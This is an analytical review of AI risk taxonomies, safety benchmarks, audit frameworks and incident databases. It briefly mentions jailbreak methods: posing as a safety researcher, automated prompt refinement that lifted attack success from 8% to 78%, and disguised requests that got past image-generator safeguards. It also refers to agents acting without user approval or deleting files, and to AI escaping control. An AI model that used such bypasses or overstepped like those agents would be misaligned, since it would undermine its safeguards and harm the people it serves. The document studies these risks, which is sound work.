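In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that warnings of future catastrophe have dominated public discussion and drawn attention away from what AI does to people and their rights now. They also object to treating risk as an objective property of a model, because someone has to decide what to name and measure. They argue that describing risk in technical terms favours technical fixes over accountability and remedies for victims.

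This is a good reason to ask who writes a taxonomy, but a weaker reason to keep separate lists. A company using only Hendrycks and colleagues' list would have no heading for discrimination, and one using only Shelby and colleagues' list would have none for weapons. Waiting for evidence of actual harm also makes little sense for a disaster that might be irreversible. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which in a world of eight billion people would mean 240 million expected deaths. But nobody can check the 3% against past cases, and a speculative probability multiplied by billions of people can outweigh almost any documented harm.

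Saeri and colleagues attempted a common ranking of the risks, partly to supply the estimates of likelihood and severity that the repository lacks. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

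The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no extra measures. Dangerous capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5%. With pragmatic measures, five risks remained above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality as well as weapons. Because harms that people already experience could also become catastrophic, it is hard to divide the risks neatly into present and extreme ones.

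The ranking itself is less convincing. It uses mean severity:

Mean severity = Σ (severity level, from 1 to 5 × probability of that level)

A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has an average score of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible harm (level 1) and catastrophe (level 5). In the survey, false information scored 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49, but their estimated chances of catastrophe were 12.8% and 21.5%. People who disagree about present and extreme risks often disagree about how to weigh moderate harm against a chance of catastrophe, which an average score doesn't show.

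The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also suspect that experts can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, which supports Domino and Weedon's complaint. The scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the team left AI welfare out of the main results and warned against treating its low scores as evidence that it is unimportant.

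A single list would work better if it recorded how strong the evidence for each risk is. The 2022 taxonomy did this roughly by labelling risks "observed" or "anticipated". Neither of the repository's schemes has an equivalent, so discrimination, which has documented victims, is listed in the same way as an AI system escaping human control.

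## How does a risk category become a rule or a test?

To test a chatbot for "hate", testers must first decide which sentences count as hateful, who asks the questions, who judges the answers, and how many bad answers are too many. Each of these decisions can change the result, even if the chatbot stays the same.

AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, is a good example because its makers have published most of their decisions. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association with companies and universities on its board. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including hate.

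### Defining hate

In AILuminate, an answer counts as hate if it demeans or dehumanises people because of their "sensitive, personal characteristics". The definition does not list these characteristics, but it excludes profession, political affiliation and criminal history. An answer that calls the members of a religion vermin therefore fails, but calling bankers or former prisoners vermin does not count as hate. The chatbot may write stories in which characters say hateful things, and it may discuss hateful views for educational purposes.

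A test for a different audience needs a different definition. Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) wrote the definition of hateful content in *MinorBench* for chatbots used by children, after studying school chat logs in which pupils had typed racist slurs. It includes even an explanation of a slur, because a child may not understand how offensive the word is and may start using it. A chatbot that explains where a slur came from could therefore pass AILuminate and fail MinorBench.

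Some definitions also leave out what is hard to check. AILuminate accepts medical, legal and financial advice as long as it includes a disclaimer, and labelers are told to ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller would pass if it also told the user to ask a doctor. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not test for inaccurate medical advice.

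### Writing the prompts

Three suppliers produced the prompts. The official test has 12,000 of them, 1,000 for each category, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train a model to pass. Developers can practise on another 12,000.

The prompts represent users who ask for harmful material directly and users who know a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They don't represent experts who keep adjusting an attack until it works. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts automatically, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A chatbot with a good score for hate therefore resists fairly unskilled users, but it may still produce hateful material for a determined one.

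The prompts also depend on what their writers recognise as hateful. The team wrote the standard in American English and in line with US cultural norms, without a public comment period. For Hindi, the main suppliers had relied on a lay understanding of Indian culture and on machine translation, and a translated American prompt is unlikely to include an insult about caste. MLCommons therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts about hate with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists.

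### Judging the answers

Reading every answer would take people too long, so AILuminate uses a group of language models as a jury. To train some of them, MLCommons had three people label each answer in a sample and took the majority verdict. MLCommons keeps the jury's models secret because a developer who knew them could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe chatbot. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the jury's judgement.

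Each model in the jury estimates how likely an answer is to be safe or unsafe. The designers measure its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Here c is either "safe" or "unsafe", and p(c) is the probability the model gives it. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 if the model gives both labels equal probability and 0.33 if it gives one of them 90%. The designers can make the jury stricter or more lenient by setting a threshold based on H. They chose to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which led to a high rate of false alarms.

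When hateful answers are rare, false alarms can greatly inflate their count. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 hateful answers to 1,000 prompts, and the jury flags all 10 but also flags 3% of the harmless answers. The jury will count about 40 hateful answers, four times the true number.

The choice of labellers matters too. For self-harm, MLCommons asked psychiatric experts at Stanford to look for unacceptable answers that an ordinary labeller might miss. The experts proposed judging each answer in light of how suicidal the user seems to be. Version 1.0 of the benchmark does not do this, though a later version may.

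Another decision is whether to count harmful answers or refusals. MinorBench counts refusals:

Refusal rate = refused prompts / all prompts in the category × 100

Khoo and colleagues warn that failing to offer a child support can make a mental health problem worse. Yet by this measure, a chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" to a child who wants to hurt herself does as well as one that also directs her to help.

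Counting refusals and counting harmful images can lead to opposite conclusions about safety. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the older image generator DALL·E 2 with openly harmful requests and with the same requests disguised as innocent ones. The disguised requests got past its safeguards more often (88% against 62%), but fewer of them produced a harmful image (7% against 13%).

### From a score to a grade

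AILuminate's score is the percentage of answers that the jury judges unsafe. To turn it into a grade, MLCommons compares it with the score of a reference system:

Relative score = chatbot's score / reference score

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and bases the reference on the worse of their scores. A model gets "Very Good" if its score relative to the reference is 0.5 or less, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, "Fair" from 1.5 up to 3, and "Poor" at 3 or more. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, 0.1% unsafe answers, which for hate allows one unsafe answer in 1,000.

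Because most grades are relative, a chatbot's grade can fall without any change in its behaviour. If better small models halve the reference score, a chatbot that used to match the reference drops from "Good" to "Fair". Relative grading encourages developers to keep improving, but it may mislead a buyer who wants to know whether a product is safe enough.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the comparison greatly reduces the effect of false alarms, since they raise the reference system's count too, but it does not remove the effect. If the reference gives 20 hateful answers and the chatbot in the example above gives 10, the true relative score is 0.5, or "Very Good". With the false alarms, the jury counts about 49 and 40, so the relative score becomes 0.8, or only "Good". Ghosh and colleagues also warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

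The overall grade gives all 12 categories equal weight, because each has the same number of prompts. A chatbot that fails 60 of the 1,000 hate prompts and no others has a failure rate of 6% for hate but only 0.5% overall. The benchmark also classifies each unsafe answer by the category of its prompt. If a question meant to elicit defamation produces a racist answer, it counts as a defamation failure.

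The auditing firm Eticas grades a system by its worst result rather than its average. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) demonstrates this with published test results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Testers put an email address into the model's context and measured how often the model revealed it. The rate was 0% without any encouragement, 51% after one example of a model revealing such data, and 84% after three. Eticas gives the model an E, the lowest grade, because its highest severity level starts at 60%. The three rates average 45%, which would have hidden the worst failure.

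The highest level begins at 30% for data that a model has memorised from its training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reason that people who type in an address have some idea that they are exposing it, while people whose data a model has memorised have no idea. Most readers of an audit will never see this threshold, which reflects a moral judgement about responsibility.

### Four lists in use

Laws and official frameworks often don't set specific numbers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems but does not define how to assess it. Companies and auditors therefore work with more specific lists.

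The main US list is the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, describe it as a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, which organisations use voluntarily. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, names its 12 risks:

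- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation (another word for hallucination)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration (how people and AI systems work together)
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- problems with components from other suppliers

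This list may change for political reasons. According to the website for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the general framework is under revision, and the White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The order concerns the general framework, but the profile includes risks closely related to all three subjects.

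The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security only for developers of the most capable models. The safety chapter names four systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society from these models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories to this chapter must also look for other systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations apply to developers of these models whether they sign or not.

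AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, extracts 314 types of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, according to Galdon Clavell and colleagues. Its companion benchmark, AIR-Bench, tests models against these categories. Other researchers have borrowed from the benchmark, including Xu and colleagues for their tests of image systems. This method makes it easy to trace a test back to a rule, but it will tend to miss harms that no government or company has restricted yet.

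AILuminate has grown since version 1.0. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports a total of 59,624 test prompts and 109 models tested, with safety tests in English, French and Chinese. A standard for agents is still in development.

| List | Categories | Source of authority | Place of hate speech | Some omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Generative AI Profile | 12 | US government agency; voluntary | Shares a category with dangerous and violent content | No category for agents or for jobs and inequality |
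| EU Code of Practice | 4 named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | EU AI Act; signing is voluntary | Not among the four | Bias, privacy and environmental harm are not among the four |
| AIR 2024 | 314 at the most detailed of four levels | Existing regulations and company policies | Separate from harassment and offensive language | Environmental impact |
| AILuminate | 12 | Agreement within an industry-led working group | Its own category | Bias, environmental impact, accuracy of advice, long conversations |

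The best length for a list of risks depends on its use. The EU's four risks would be a poor guide for a company that screens job applicants, but they focus a few powerful developers on dangers those developers are well placed to prevent. AIR's 314 types are more useful for writing test questions, though an auditor would struggle to examine all of them in one product.

### One deployment at a time

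In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that assessors cannot apply a broad taxonomy whole to a particular product. False statements are a serious risk when people ask a chatbot about politics, but perhaps a small one when they ask it for fiction. A general taxonomy has one entry for both, and an assessor who works through every entry will waste time on some risks and examine others too superficially.

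Their remedy is a collection of RiskCards, each describing one risk in enough detail for assessors to decide whether it matters for their product. This is their card for hate speech, slightly reworded:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Hate speech |
| Description | Derogatory speech toward or about a group defined by an identity characteristic |
| Place in taxonomies | "Toxic language" in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy; a representational harm in Shelby and colleagues' |
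| Who may suffer which harm | Readers: psychological; the group described: social; the publisher: legal |
| Evidence of harm | Hate speech is often illegal; three legal references |
| What must happen for harm to occur | The publisher is at risk only if it publishes the text without disavowing it; the other harms come from the text itself |
| Example | A prompt starts a sentence about "the problem with" Black people, and the model completes it by accusing them of not trying hard enough |
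| Notes | A reference to an overview of datasets |

To use the cards, assessors first describe the product and its users, for instance a web page that translates whatever people type into it. They then choose the relevant cards and testers with the right knowledge. If the risk is stereotyping, the testers should include members of the groups concerned. The testers try to provoke each failure by hand, starting from the example on the card, and record whether each prompt worked. Afterwards they add what they learned to the shared collection.

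Context matters for the translation page because a journalist translating a politician's racist speech needs the racist words in the translation. A test that counts every hateful output as a failure would penalise the page for translating accurately. An assessor with the card would instead look for hate that the model had added.

Derczynski and colleagues prefer testing by hand partly because automatic graders become outdated. Some flagged every message containing "toot" as profane, which caused trouble when the social network Mastodon used the word for its posts. But testing by hand is slow, and two teams may get different results for the same model, which is why Ghosh and colleagues chose an automatic jury. A standard automatic test suits a buyer comparing 20 chatbots, while testing by hand suits a hospital that is about to install one and needs to know how it fails with patients.

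The cards set no limit on how many failures are acceptable. The starter set includes only risks with documented harm, so it would leave out many that Weidinger and colleagues labelled "anticipated". A company that chooses its own cards can also leave out inconvenient ones. Derczynski and colleagues recommend keeping assessors separate from the model's provider, but they can't specify who should be responsible when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it into an app.

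### Where the audit frameworks are thin

Auditors also need to know which rules a test result is relevant to. Eticas matched its taxonomy, which has 10 categories and 70 subcategories, to 18 other frameworks, including laws, technical standards and academic lists. Bias, privacy and security each had close matches in at least ten frameworks. Of the 12 risks in the NIST profile, the Eticas taxonomy covers seven directly and four partially. It leaves out the remaining risk, intellectual property, because Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider copyright and patent questions to be outside what an audit of a system can measure.

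The frameworks cover agents much less. Five of the 18 have a close match for the category, two have a weak one (the EU's AI Act and NIST's general framework), and 11 have none. Three of the five are recent and contain rules or security advice written for agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since laws and standards take years to negotiate and most of these were written before agents were widely used.

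The result deserves some caution because Eticas sells audits and its own staff did the matching by hand. They found no match for agents in the MIT repository, although the repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks and the Eticas category includes failures among several agents. The law also still applies to agents when a category is missing. An agent that leaks medical records breaks the same privacy rules as a chatbot that does. But auditors lack guidance on failures specific to agents, such as deleting files after reading too much into an instruction.

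Matching a category to a law is also much easier than testing for it. Eticas has tried its complete procedure, from test to grade, on only some subcategories of privacy and bias. It has published its severity thresholds for the email example but keeps most of the others private, so a client cannot easily check whether another auditor would have given the same grade.

### Why slow harms go untested

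AILuminate's procedure works when a grader can recognise the problem by reading one answer. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whoever receives them, so a computer can send thousands of prompts, label each answer as safe or unsafe and count the results. MLCommons says it left bias out of the benchmark because detecting it can take a longer context or repeated interactions.

Counterfactual tests can still make bias fit this procedure. An MLCommons group is developing pairs of prompts, such as a question about a girl who wants to do ballet and the same question about a boy, and compares how positive the answers are. The group keeps the problem manageable by covering only stereotypes about two genders in English-speaking US settings. The test may miss some of these stereotypes, because a chatbot could encourage the girl to dance and suggest football to the boy in an equally positive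 tone.

Other harms don't show up in the text. A user can slowly become dependent on a companion chatbot even if each message is harmless, and a copywriter can lose her job because the model's answers are good. Prompts can't test for environmental impact, which Ghosh and colleagues call "untestable", but engineers can measure electricity use. Researchers have also studied dependence by following people for weeks. Such studies need participants and often data that only the developer has, and the model may have been replaced by the time the results are ready.

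A developer can repeat a prompt test every time it changes a model, so these tests are likely to influence products more than a study published a year later. They may soon influence purchases too. MLCommons (2026) plans to condense AILuminate results into a risk label for non-specialist buyers and managers. The plan's backers include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI systems themselves. If the label covers the same 12 hazards, a company choosing a chatbot to screen job applicants could see a good grade and not realise that nobody had tested it for discrimination.

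## Do the categories match the harm that has been reported?

Nearly every harm in the incident databases fits a category researchers had already listed, but the lists and tests don't concentrate on the most frequent harms. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied categories from earlier taxonomies to 499 incidents involving generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. They found only one harm missing from the earlier lists, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". For example, magazines closed their submission portals because of a flood of machine-written stories. People who classify incidents using an existing list tend to fit them into its categories, which makes the close fit weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

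### What the 499 incidents contain

The incidents come from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). People submit reports to both, and editors review them. Li and colleagues left out a third source, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

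Two of the researchers coded the incidents. They trained together on a random tenth, then coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident, they recorded the kind of output, up to two harmed groups, up to two harms, and every failure mode that applied. They ended up with 41 harms in 12 categories.

| Category of harm | Times recorded | A frequent harm within it |
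|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
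| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks (11) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Excessive energy consumption (1) |

The label "autonomy" is misleading, because nearly all of the 178 entries concern impersonation or the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. The coders recorded coercion or manipulation only four times, and put it under psychological harm.

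In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues classed fraud and impersonation as "anticipated", but impersonation is now the most common harm in the data. Stereotyping, the first entry on their list and the subject of many benchmarks, appears only 12 times. Part of this mismatch arises because the 2022 taxonomy covers language models, while only 219 of the 499 incidents involve systems that produce text alone.

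The 14 failure modes fall into four groups, according to the stage at which something went wrong. One incident can have several failure modes.

- Use (301 incidents): malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), and disputes over whether someone used AI at all (7)
- Development and evaluation (118): hallucination (56), failure to meet the norms of a situation (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety guardrails (13), and lack of common sense (2)
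- Design (112): problems with collecting and using data (86), poor training data (25), and demands on resources (3)
- Release (9): uses that the developer did not anticipate (6), and unclear information about a model's limits (3)

### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

About 60% of the incidents involve a use-related failure, and 40% involve malicious use. Many of the malicious cases used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. Criminals have imitated the voices of company executives to get money, and people have made pornographic images of others without their knowledge.

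Other incidents required both a model error and a user's mistake. A Canadian lawyer cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and said she had not realised that it could do this. Li and colleagues code such cases as both hallucination and improper use, because the false citations would have done no harm if the lawyer had checked them. They conclude that teaching the public how these systems fail could prevent some incidents even if the systems stay the same.

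The finding that most incidents stem from use depends partly on a coding rule. The coders looked for the problem that "most proximally contributed to the harm", and a person who makes a pornographic deepfake is closer to the harm than the company that released the model. This helps explain why malicious use appears 198 times and failed guardrails only 13. Yet whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it relied on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. The data are good evidence that people misuse generative AI, but not that developers could have done nothing about it.

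The second main finding is that most incidents hurt people who were not using the system. All but one of the autonomy harms fell on people or organisations other than the user, and all but one of the political and economic harms fell on society. Only reputational harms tended to fall on those who used, developed or deployed the system. When these people or organisations were harmed, the most common failure was hallucination.

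Another coding rule may exaggerate this pattern. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group affected. This favours harm to society over harm to a single user.

*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of AI incidents in general, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Li and colleagues, it classified 639 incidents and found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system and that most of the harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, and cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues in which most harms also fell on someone other than the user.

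This explanation is plausible, since the victim of a failed driver-assistance system is often the driver, whereas the victim of a deepfake may never have used the software. But the two studies also differ in method, because Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents. It will be hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from generative AI itself until someone applies the same method to both sets of incidents.

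### What developers and researchers write about

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared reported incidents with what experts expect to go wrong. They took the developers' view from model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its limits. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content. Most still contained the template's instruction to fill them in.

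The researchers' view came from the 967 entries in the AI Risk Repository at the time, and the incidents were the 869 in the AI Incident Database at the time. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. The first row of the table combines two of these domains.

| Domain | Model cards | Research | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity; system safety and failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
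| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers over-represent bias and toxicity (44%, against 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% against 24%), which are the problems they meet when testing a model. Researchers give more space to privacy, overreliance, and damage to jobs, equality and the environment. Deliberate misuse makes up a larger share of the incident database than of the other two sources, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents.

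The figures for developers are the least reliable of the three. Rao and colleagues counted every mention of a risk, even though 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. The percentages therefore reflect which passages developers copy most, and may be a poor measure of the risks each developer had considered.

Rao and colleagues also treat the incidents inconsistently. They describe a blind spot among the experts when incidents outnumber expert warnings, as with fraud. But when warnings outnumber incidents, as with harm to society, they call the researchers forward-looking, because slow harms take longer to reach the news. This explanation undermines their claim about fraud, because a database that misses slow harms will show a larger share of fraud even if the amount of fraud is the same.

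More recent totals have the same gap. The AI Incident Database has 988 incidents classified by the repository's domains, including 283 malicious uses and 261 system failures. Only about 40, or 4%, involve human-computer interaction or socioeconomic and environmental harm. These proportions can change quickly. TIME reports that incidents of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving human-computer interaction rose, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", a popular name for delusions linked to chatbot use.

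### What people describe on Reddit

People also report AI harms on social media, where they don't have to convince an editor that an event matters. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from Reddit posts without starting from an existing list. A language model searched 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and selected 575,000 that appeared to describe harm from AI. It summarized these in 1.6 million short phrases, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", and merged phrases with similar meanings. It then sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

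The selection was deliberately loose, to avoid missing new kinds of harm. In a check of 100 posts, only 70% of those the model had selected concerned harm from AI. At that rate, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 posts would not belong, although later steps should filter out some of them. The largest category, user frustration, applies to 45% of posts and consists mostly of routine complaints. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies come next at 16%, followed by psychological distress at 14%.

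Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains. Their categories fully cover 13 subdomains, partly cover eight and miss three. They also include several harms that the repository does not list separately. For example, delivery drivers describe pay algorithms they find unpredictable and manipulative, and office workers complain that managers impose AI tools and leave them to correct the output.

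About 8,500 posts express grief over a companion chatbot that was lost or changed. Their number peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Incident databases would probably not record a product update as a harmful event.

Rowe and colleagues also divide privacy into four categories: exposure of personal data, leaks of business secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance. They contrast this with the repository's single privacy category. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the repository places surveillance under malicious actors.

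Reddit is a poor source for harms that no individual can easily trace to an AI system. The three subdomains missing from the Reddit taxonomy include AI welfare and the concentration of power. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing, who has to know about the harm to report it. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that a model rejected her because of her name.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The dataset includes fears about AI as well as experiences with it, if the fear itself causes distress, so the number of posts in a category doesn't show how many harmful events occurred.

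The Reddit data make Li and colleagues' second finding look less general. Journalists have good reason to cover a deepfake of a politician, which harms third parties, while people on Reddit mostly write about themselves, so the two sources tend to record different victims. Li and colleagues also suggest that slow harms such as isolation and addiction may fall largely on users, which could change the balance between harm to users and harm to third parties.

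### What an incident count can prove

An incident report can establish that a kind of harm is possible, which is enough to move a risk from "anticipated" to "observed". It is much harder to infer how common the harm is. A category's share of a database depends on how often the harm occurs and on how likely each case is to be reported:

Share of category A = (N_A × r_A) / Σ(N × r)

N is the number of harmful events in a category, r is the proportion that reaches the database, and the sum covers all categories. Suppose that 1,000 people lose money to AI scams and 1,000 become dependent on a chatbot. If 5% of the scams and 0.1% of the cases of dependence are reported, the database will contain 50 scams and one case of dependence. Scams will make up 98% of the entries, although the two harms are equally common. A database also doesn't record how often people used AI without trouble, so it can't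 be used to calculate a rate of harm per use.

Some kinds of harm are almost certainly reported more often than others. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, notes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them.

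The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to politics or the information ecosystem. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of risk before or afterwards. US rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors.

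How common a harm appears also depends on the database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Removing duplicates may exaggerate the difference, but a researcher who used only the AI Incident Database could easily conclude that harm to children was rare.

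Even when an incident is well reported, it may be unclear whether anyone was harmed. When the evidence was insufficient, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that she suffered significantly. Entries like this record possible harm, which is closer to a risk in the terms used here.

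This probably matters most for the 95 cases of political manipulation, since reporters can rarely establish that a fake video changed anyone's vote, even when they can show that it circulated. Imagining the worst is reasonable when looking for hazards, but it makes the totals unsuitable as a measure of damage. Allmendinger and colleagues were stricter and first checked whether the reports they took from the OECD monitor described harm that had occurred.

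Severity is also difficult to judge. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is reason for caution about the tracker's severity ratings, which a language model produces.

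Harms that build up slowly are also harder to record, because both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies that it must be sudden. A translator whose work dwindles over three years has no such event to report. In the 499 incidents, the coders recorded job loss, addiction, overreliance and excessive energy consumption once each. They deliberately did not speculate about long-term effects, so these counts are almost no evidence of how common each harm is.

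Counting incidents also gives a scam with one victim the same weight as a failure that affects millions, and it cannot include a disaster that has not happened. In Rao and colleagues' data, which end in January 2025, AI systems pursuing their own goals account for less than 1% of incidents. Few people at that time were using agents that could act on such goals, and Reddit posts about agents taking actions their users had not approved rose steeply only in early 2026.

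The rarity of a harm in a database is better evidence that it is uncommon if nearly every case would have attracted attention. That may be true of fatal crashes involving self-driving cars, but not of dependence on a chatbot, because even the user may not recognise it for months.

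## How can a risk be assessed at the scale of a society?

Incident databases tend to miss effects that build up slowly, such as a loss of trust in the news. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposes looking for such effects directly, as the outermost of three layers of evaluation.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

A capability evaluation examines the AI system by itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. A human interaction evaluation examines what people use the system for, whether they believe it, and whether it works equally well for all of them. A systemic impact evaluation examines the society, economy or natural environment around the system and its users. If a chatbot recommends wrong doses of a painkiller, a capability evaluation counts the wrong doses, a human interaction evaluation measures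 how many people would take them, and a systemic impact evaluation checks whether hospitals are treating more overdoses than before.

Weidinger and colleagues took the idea from system safety, a branch of engineering. Engineers once examined each part of a system separately and treated the combined results as a test of the whole. This worked in industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes, but it fails where people and software can interact in many ways. Suppose a nurse types the number on a label into a hospital pump, and the pump delivers exactly that number. If the label is in milligrams and the pump expects millilitres, the patient gets the wrong dose, although the nurse and the pump would each pass a separate test. Weidinger cites aerospace engineering as a success of the whole-system approach in remarks summarised by the US National Academies.

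Testing a language model alone can overstate or understate the harm it causes. Reviewers of the Kenyan clinics found no harm from GPT-4o's bad recommendations, whereas a copywriter can lose work to a model that passes every safety test. Some failures also appear only in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of agents that rely on outdated information. Capability tests can warn of a harm, but researchers have to study people or society to establish that it occurred.

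The boundaries between the layers are gradual. Testers who try to get instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot, for example, learn both what the model can produce and how hard it would be for a criminal to get it. The layers also do not have to be assessed in order. Researchers can begin to assess systemic impact before a system exists by studying a comparable technology.

### Misinformation, layer by layer

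In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Weidinger and colleagues mention the picture in a case study of misinformation, where they propose different measurements at each layer.

| Layer | What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Factual accuracy | Check outputs against reference works, or ask people to look for supporting sources |
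| | Credibility | Rate how realistic the output seems |
| | Social relevance | Ask journalists and fact-checkers which content could do most damage, for example before an election |
| Human interaction | Deception | Test whether people can recognise synthetic or false content |
| | Persuasion | Measure whether exposure changes beliefs or behaviour |
| Systemic impact | Public trust | Follow trust in the media across a whole population |
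| | Spread of synthetic content | Estimate how much of what people read and watch is false and machine-made |

Credibility and relevance matter as well as accuracy. A video of a cat scuba diving is as false as the Pentagon picture, but it will hardly mislead anyone. Credibility is hard to measure because automatic scores of realism often disagree with human judgement, and relevance is hard to measure because what counts as newsworthy varies from place to place. Accuracy tests go out of date when knowledge is changing, as it did with Covid-19.

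The persuasion experiments with political conversations belong to the second layer. People can also mistakenly reject something true, and a measure meant to prevent one mistake can encourage another. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some content as fake makes people more likely to believe unlabelled content. A company that checked only whether its labels were correct would miss this effect.

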